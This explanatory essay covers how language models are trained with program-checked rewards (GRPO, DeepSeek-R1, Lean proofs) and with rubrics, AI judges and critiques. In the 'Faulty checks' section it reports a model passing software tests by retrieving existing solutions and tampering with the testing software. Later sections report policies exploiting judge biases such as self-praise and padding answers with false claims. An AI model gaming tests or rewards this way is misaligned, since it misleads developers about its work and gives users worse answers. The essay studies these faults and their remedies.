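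Progress on hard-to-verify tasks is also harder to see, so the contrast with easy-to-verify tasks may look sharper than it is. The 2026 LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models each made three attempts to reproduce an experiment from an AI safety paper. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but a count of how many of 14 requirements each attempt met showed that the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. The early attempts were so poor that a check could hardly have distinguished between them, so in 2023 the task itself would have looked unverifiable. This is one task, mostly coding, marked against the post's own list of requirements, and it doesn't establish that research ideas or essays have improved in the same hidden way.

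There is some direct evidence that training can improve writing that no program can check. Motwani and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write short fiction, using a frozen copy of the same model to compare its stories. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5 per cent of the time. But beating a small model is a modest achievement, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that off-the-shelf AI judges systematically underrate expert human writing relative to fluent model prose. Training on such verdicts would teach a model to write worse. If the aim of a story is to please its readers, though, their preference is close to a direct measure of success, unlike a chemist's preference for one untested molecule over another.

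Persuasion is harder to reconcile with a strong reading of Wei's claim. Measuring a change of opinion takes a whole conversation and gives a noisy result, yet current models are better than champion debaters at changing opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues had not trained them on listeners' reactions. Such skills can come from imitation or spill over from training on other tasks. Karpathy allows for both routes, but he considers imitation the weaker one and says developers can only hope for spillover. Toner's best guess in 2025 was that automatic checks would reach only a small proportion of the tasks people care about, and that spillover combined with small, hand-made datasets would cover many more. Persuasion may be an especially favourable case, because the corpus contains many arguments and people's replies to them, whereas it has no measurements of a molecule that nobody has made.

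## Mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer

In contest mathematics and much of programming, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model with rewards from a program that checks its answers. The model can learn to produce answers that no human judge would have chosen, if the check is sound and the model sometimes succeeds.

### One round of training

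The best-known algorithm for RLVR is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One round of training on one problem goes as follows.

1. The developer picks a problem from the training set, such as a contest problem with the answer 15.
2. The policy writes a group of attempts, here eight. Each contains some reasoning and a final answer.
3. A program finds the final answer in each attempt and compares it with the answer key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
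4. The software turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better that attempt did than its group.
5. An update makes each attempt's tokens more or less probable, in proportion to its advantage.

The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58.

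| Right attempts out of eight | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes count for more, but the model still learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of its groups of eight will contain no right answer. Developers therefore look for problems that the model sometimes solves.

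PPO, the older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves memory and computation. Both limit how far one round can move the policy. If $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the quantity that training raises for that token is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

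where "clip" holds $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, a token in a right attempt that starts with a probability of 0.30 earns nothing further once it passes 0.36.

All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so if a correct attempt contains a mistake that didn't affect the answer, the update reinforces the mistake too. Over many attempts, though, the steps that tend to lead to correct answers get the most reinforcement.

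### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek tested how far this method could go by running GRPO directly on a base model, without any demonstrations first. It called the result R1-Zero. Fixed rules determined the rewards. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the key, and in programming, it compiled the code and ran tests. The rules also rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from the final answer. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models at this stage because the policy might learn to exploit them.

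One of the tests was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent. The attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and in more of them the model went back over its earlier steps. Nobody had written demonstrations of this for R1-Zero, though its corpus would have contained many worked solutions written by people.

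R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched languages partway through, and the rewards penalised neither problem. To train the finished R1, DeepSeek brought back demonstrations and added reward models trained on preferences. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same contest.

### What people still supply

Training R1-Zero required no human judges, but people had written most of what it learned from. Its base model was trained on human text, and people had worked out the answers to the contest problems.

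In programming, people also write the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes turning pull requests, the changes that programmers submit to public software projects, into training tasks. The team's software separates each fix from its accompanying tests and restores the project to its broken state. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. They then determine the model's reward.

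Developers can also ask a coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs) to write the checks. *Veritas* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the agent can test ordinary code by running it, but the attempts that a new check will have to judge don't exist yet. The study's software guides the agent through writing the checks. On four benchmarks, the resulting checks agreed with the official verdicts better than those from seven other set-ups, and they erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions.

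With GRPO, rejecting a right answer is usually safer than accepting a wrong one. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. If the check rejects one of them, its advantage is −0.38 and the other's rises to +2.65. If the check rejects both, the model learns nothing from the group. But if all eight are wrong and the check accepts one, that wrong attempt gets +2.65, the strongest reinforcement a group of eight can give. Wrongly rejecting answers does more damage when the check always rejects the same kind of right solution, because training then discourages it.

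### From a final answer to a proof

A model earns the reward on an AIME problem if its final number is right, whatever its reasoning. Research mathematics usually requires a proof, which has no final number to check. In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. It noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is harder to establish without expert review for these problems than for short-answer ones.

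Formal proof offers another way to check. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A very short one looks like this:

```
theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

Everything before `:=` states the theorem that $a + b = b + a$ for all natural numbers. The rest is the proof, in this case a reference to an earlier theorem. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof.

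Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions, as with any claim about all numbers that are both above 2 and below 2.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't establish that a written proof of the same theorem is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, while the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so the proof that Lean accepted was not the one they had supplied.

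They found the same kind of mismatch in a much more important proof. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

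One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the most similar estimate in the Lean code needs five and uses a different infinite series. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen said that the Lean code probably reflects a solution, and OpenAI said that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

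In a later case the dispute was about the statement being proved. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Existence is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists convened by the company compared the Lean statement with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, objects that the official description of the problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless the solver also establishes further properties, and running Lean again won't settle that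 objection.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, between these two announcements, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that five years earlier, language models had struggled with primary-school word problems. By the paper's count, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI has not named the model, and outsiders can't tell how much of its ability came from RLVR.

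The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9 per cent of them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so this percentage is not quite a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the company to publish the failures too.

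According to Leech and colleagues, about 156 of the 372 results (42 per cent) had a complete Lean proof. Quanta Magazine reports that about a third came with formal proofs. By either figure, more than half had no machine check on the day of release.

One of the checked results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The manuscript proves the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8, but nobody had previously proved any fixed bound below 1. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, so a mismatch between the statement and the intended theorem is unlikely. Leech and colleagues report that somebody has replicated the check.

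A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Because the manuscripts build on one another, an error in one can invalidate others. A claimed answer to a famous question about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

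Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but few people have read the manuscripts closely. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician told a colleague that one was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Published human mathematics also contains errors. The startup Axiom Math says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages.

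The argument against human signals doesn't apply to the machine-checked results or to AlphaEvolve's hexagons. Few people could recognise a correct proof of several hundred pages on sight, but Lean can check one, so a training procedure could reward it. The models still relied on what people had written. The Yang–Mills proof, for instance, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

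Lean checks whether a theorem follows, but mathematicians also care whether it is relevant to their field, which no program can yet judge for them. Kevin Buzzard, who works on formal proof at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field of number theory and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### Faulty checks

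Most RLVR uses simpler checks than Lean, and these checks make more mistakes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four programs that compare mathematical answers with a key. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as by adding a full stop. The programs should have accepted every rewritten answer, but their acceptance rates ranged from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent. Spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures in the default version of one popular checker.

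Xin also tried wrong answers that were off by one. Three of the programs rejected them all. The fourth ignored differences of up to one part in 10,000, so it accepted every one when the right answer was 10,000 or more. AIME answers stop at 999, so this flaw would never show up on AIME problems.

She did not train any models, but the two faults would probably affect training differently. If a checker rejects answers that end in a full stop, the policy can learn to leave it out without getting worse at mathematics. If a checker accepts near misses, a slightly wrong method gets the same reward as an exact one.

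Software tests can be too lenient as well. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-fixing tasks that programmers screened for quality. Xin cites Rajan's finding that the tests for 28.5 per cent of these tasks accept incorrect fixes.

The Qwen Team studied training a model on tests like these and first found faults in the tasks. Some instructions referred to private discussions that the model couldn't read, and some tests required the model to reproduce a spelling mistake from the original code. Tasks that the model never solved were much more often of poor quality, so repeated failure does not always mean that a problem is hard.

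The model also found ways to pass the tests without solving the tasks itself. It retrieved an existing solution in 4.3 per cent of its training attempts, and 72 per cent of these passed, compared with 60 per cent of all attempts. It tampered with the testing software more often, in 8.3 per cent of attempts, but only 41 per cent of these passed. After the team filtered out bad tasks and monitored the model's behaviour, its rate of solving tasks by cheating fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent, and its rate of solving them honestly rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent. If both are shares of all tasks, the overall pass rate fell from 69 to 61 per cent, so someone looking only at the test results would have seen a decline even though the model had become better at programming.

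The team concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve. Its experiments support this for software, where tests cover only part of what a user wants and a more capable model finds more of the gaps. The conclusion is less convincing for formal proof, because Lean's check of a given statement doesn't become less reliable as models get stronger. The supply of useful problems can still run out, because once the model solves every problem on all eight attempts, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal.

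Developers can't find all these faults by watching the rewards. If a checker accepts an answer, the training record is the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. They propose auditing some of the answers and using the results to correct the training updates. In their experiments, this reduced the number of wrong answers accepted and increased the share of right answers.

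Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about a different kind of error. They trained small Qwen models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on medical, legal and financial questions, using other language models to grade the answers against rubrics. They compared these graders with three expensive models, which also scored the trained Qwen models. The grader that agreed most with the expensive models did not always produce the best Qwen model. Gemma 4 26B, a cheap grader, achieved 95 per cent of the available improvement on average, at about 1 per cent of the cost of grading with the expensive models.

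GRPO may explain part of this tolerance. If a grader scores every answer 0.2 too high, the group's mean also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. Only errors that change the relative scores within a group can distort training. Plesner and colleagues also found that a poor grader sometimes left the policy worse than before training.

The two sides tested different things. Xin measured format and rounding errors without training on them, while the Qwen Team trained a model that could learn to get around a test. Plesner and colleagues studied the natural mistakes of AI graders, but measured success by the judgements of other AI graders, which may share those mistakes. Their result is a good reason not to put too much effort into small gains in a grader's agreement scores, but it doesn't show that a policy can safely train on a test it can cheat.

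### New abilities or sharper ones

Researchers disagree about whether the elicitation view, that later training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, holds for RLVR. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, approached this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, its chance of doing so within $k$ attempts is

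$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set on 5 per cent of attempts. After training, it solves 60 per cent of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but it can solve fewer problems in total. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. The base models already gave a reasonable probability to most of the trained models' solutions. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could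 solve.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found further evidence that training can draw out existing abilities. They rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Models from other families improved little with random rewards.

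One reply is that pass@k gives credit for luck. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23 per cent chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if the answer was right and a judge model found the reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME even with many attempts. But the result depends on the judge model. Yue and colleagues had also read some of the base models' solutions themselves and found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems they examined.

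A second reply is that most of the runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Training helped most on the tasks where the base model had done worst.

These results are easier to reconcile if a solution is seen as a chain of steps. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It will complete the whole chain once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90 per cent, the model will complete the chain 59 per cent of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but it can now solve a problem that it would practically never have solved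 before. Short training runs on problems of similar difficulty offer little opportunity for this kind of improvement, which may be why Yue and colleagues did not see it. If the base model never gets one of the steps right, however, training on right-or-wrong rewards will not teach it that step.

### Tasks without a check

RLVR would matter much more if practice on checkable problems also improved a model at other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning-tuned models. Most of those that had improved at mathematics did not improve as much elsewhere.

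The training method seemed to affect the results. When the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone, the version trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other subjects, while the version trained by imitating solutions often lost some of its general abilities. This is evidence of transfer between subjects, but it is weaker evidence of transfer to tasks that no program can check, because much of the testing used questions with known answers, which a program can score.

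*Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a comparison between o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and the older GPT-4o on difficult open-ended prompts. People strongly preferred o1-preview's answers for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some tasks that were mainly writing. The gains seem to have carried over to open-ended tasks that called for step-by-step reasoning. However, both models are old and people's preferences are an imperfect measure of quality, so the comparison doesn't show how far such gains carry over in newer models.

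Reasoning skills help when the necessary facts are in the prompt or the training corpus. A model trained on contest problems may calculate a child's dose of medicine more reliably, because the dose follows from the child's weight and a published rule. It may also get better at inferring a new drug molecule's properties from earlier measurements, but training on mathematics doesn't provide missing measurements.

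## Grading with rubrics, AI judges and critics where no program can check

Doctors don't have time to grade every answer in a reinforcement learning run. Developers therefore ask people to write their judgement in a form that a language model can apply repeatedly, such as a list of criteria, a reference answer or a few general principles. Developers also have models write critiques or argue opposite sides of a question to help human judges.

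### From a rubric to a reward

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark work consistently. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics that score broad qualities from "atomic" ones, in which each criterion is only whether an answer does one particular thing. These yes-or-no criteria are easy to turn into a reward.

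Suppose a patient reports chest pain that has lasted 20 minutes and asks what to do. A doctor might write three criteria, and an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs) might mark one answer like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance now | 5 | Yes |
| Tells the patient not to drive to hospital | 3 | Yes |
| Explains why the pain could be serious | 2 | No |

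The judge receives the patient's question, the answer and the criteria, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each criterion. With $w_k$ for the weights and $s_k$ for these verdicts, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k} = \frac{5 \times 1 + 3 \times 1 + 2 \times 0}{5 + 3 + 2} = 0.8.$$

Training then continues as it does for mathematics problems. If four answers to this patient earn 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.00, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. A check that required all three criteria would have given the last three answers the same reward, although two of them could save the patient's life.

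### Who writes the criteria

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, has the largest set of medical rubrics written by doctors. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop the test, which contains 5,000 conversations about health. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. Leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they still handled emergencies unreliably.

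Some companies pay specialists to write ten criteria by hand for every training prompt, which is expensive. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write the criteria instead. GPT-4o or o3-mini turned a reference answer into a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical amount), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The two criteria with the highest weights in the rubric are applying the formula and recommending about 150. A judge can apply both without knowing how to treat acidosis, because the reference answer supplies the medical knowledge.

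Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their best version, the judge read the rubric and gave a single overall rating, which worked better than adding up fixed weights for the rubric's items. This version scored up to 31 per cent higher (in relative terms) on HealthBench than one trained on the judge's overall rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7 per cent.

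GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. This objection applies less to GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which doctors' own rubrics were available, and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
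|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The difference between the last two rows is too small to mean much. The model wrote criteria about as useful as the doctors' when it had a good answer to work from, and less useful ones when it had to rely on its own medical knowledge.

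Experts can also supply the knowledge by explaining their grades. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to reword questions so that a search engine would find the right documents (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*). Specialists graded only about 100 rewordings and gave their reasons. The researchers condensed those reasons into four weighted criteria, checked the resulting scores against held-out expert grades, and combined the scores with an automatic measure of the search results.

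The combined reward differed between attempts in 44 per cent of groups, compared with 6.5 per cent for a right-or-wrong reward, so GRPO could learn from far more groups. Search results improved by up to 6 or 7 per cent, depending on the measure. But the experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers. It shows that a small amount of expert time can produce a usable reward, but not how well this works on financial questions without an answer key.

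### The judge's own errors

Even a good rubric depends on the model that applies it. AI judges tend to favour long answers, flattery and answers that praise themselves, and some prefer whichever answer comes first. Researchers can cancel the order bias by running each comparison in both orders. The other biases are harder to remove because they depend on the text itself.

How often a judge wrongly credits an answer depends heavily on the judge's strength. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. Measured against the panel's majority verdict, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10 per cent of all the medical criteria it checked and 20 per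 cent of the science criteria. For GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model that costs much more to run, the figures were about 5 per cent in both subjects.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a judge to study whether a policy would discover the bias. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout, a blessing or self-praise. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the total and tracked the score without the bonus separately.

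The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. It found features fastest when they already tended to appear in good answers. On a set of instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting favoured words at about step 116, but didn't begin exploiting self-praise, which went with worse answers early in training, until about step 478. Training with the self-praise bonus also made the model worse at its task, lowering its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any bonus raised it to 47.4.

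### How policies exploit a rubric

Policies also exploit ordinary judges, which have no planted bonus. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and measured what share, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent with no upward trend. Some rise would occur even without exploitation, because a policy that already meets the easy criteria has fewer real gains left to make. But the model trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench after step 200, while the other kept improving.

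In about a third of their mistakes, the judges accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. They also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for a related topic in place of the exact point. In the chest-pain example, a judge might accept "avoid exerting yourself" as a warning not to drive.

A more accurate judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about 1 point higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

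The make-up of the rubrics may explain the decline. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90 per cent of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried less than 9 per cent. It is easy for a doctor to list what good advice should mention, but nearly impossible to list every way it might mislead. The policy therefore earned more reward by adding material, and its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. This is a correlation from single training runs, and AI judges also assessed overall quality, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

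Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers. On difficult HealthBench prompts, GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 per cent, while Claude's peaked at 31 per cent around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A fixed difference in strictness would not explain these declines, because Claude's scores would then have been lower but still rising.

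Their remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. All the answers to one prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. Late in training, the remedy raised Claude's average score from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on the medical prompts and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on the science ones. Scores still declined, but more slowly, and the peak scores hardly changed. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have done about as well, although finding the peak requires a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much.

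Another approach is to give the judge less to do. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each rubric into criteria that a program can check and criteria that need a judge. For example, if a criterion concerns a drug dose, a language model would find the dose in the answer and a program would compare it with the correct figure. The language model never receives the correct figure, so it can't mistakenly copy that figure as the answer's dose.

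They also changed how scores add up, so that failing one essential criterion reduces the whole reward to 0. Without this rule, an answer in the chest-pain example that never mentions an ambulance can score 0.5 by meeting the other two criteria. On 15 tests of questions about images, the method averaged between 0.8 and 1.7 points more than training on the final answer alone, and audits found that it accepted fewer wrong answers.

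### Comparing with an expert's answer

An expert who has no time to write criteria may still have written a good answer, which a judge can use as a reference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested how much this helps by having 11 fairly weak open models judge pairs of answers that people had already compared. The models picked the answer people preferred 73.7 per cent of the time without a reference, and 79.1 per cent of the time with a reference written by GPT-4o and instructions on how to use it. The instructions mattered, since an earlier prompt that supplied the same references with less guidance reached only 74.0 per cent.

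Most of the benefit therefore came from a model that had more knowledge than the judges. Even GPT-4o became a better judge when people wrote the references.

Shi and colleagues then used the method to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate reference answers written by DeepSeek-V3, then judged its own outputs against those references and was trained on the judgements with DPO. The models scored about 5 points higher on one popular test and 4 points higher on another than the same models trained on judgements made without references. Both tests use AI judges, which may share some of the biases that the training rewarded.

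A reference can also hold a model back. The judge was instructed to discourage content that went beyond the reference. This keeps answers short, but an answer that improves on the expert's may lose marks.

For questions with short answers, a reference answer can replace the judge. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes its reasoning, and the software then replaces the policy's own answer with the reference answer. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer after that reasoning, so reasoning that makes the correct answer 60 per cent likely earns 0.6. When only one wording of the answer counts as correct, this is the average reward that an exact-match check would give if the policy answered many times after the same reasoning.

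The method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 59.8 to 67.2 per cent on a test of subjects from law to chemistry. The same model scored slightly lower, 65.9 per cent, with a specially trained AI verifier. The training answers were all under seven tokens long, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on essays or medical advice.

### Feedback from written principles

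Principles are more general than rubrics because developers write them once and apply them to every prompt. The founding example is *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a short list of principles to make a chatbot less harmful. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. It then learned to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People still judged which answers were helpful, but they did not have to label harmful ones.

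This works when the model can already interpret the principle and detect when an answer breaks it. A model trained on a lot of text about poisoning can recognise instructions for it. A principle such as "choose the more accurate answer" adds no facts, so the model can apply it only to answers whose accuracy it can already judge.

In later experiments with rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues found that the model did worse with the same generic criteria for every question, such as whether the answer was concise and correct, than with criteria written for each question. Yang and colleagues add that a generic criterion is easier to exploit. For example, a policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary may satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the answer contains.

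Broad principles do save a great deal of labour where the same standard applies everywhere. Shan and Shao list OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment (2024) among several later methods that also rely on a fixed set of principles.

### Critiques and debate

A model can also help people judge an output by writing a critique instead of giving a score. The critique points out possible faults, and the person decides whether they are real. For example, a critique might show a doctor that the advice on chest pain recommends aspirin even though the patient mentioned an aspirin allergy. The doctor may have missed this on a quick reading but can confirm it in seconds.

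In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques written by a language model helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a stronger critic for code. On code with naturally occurring errors, judges preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer of these false bugs than the critic alone, and caught about as many real ones.

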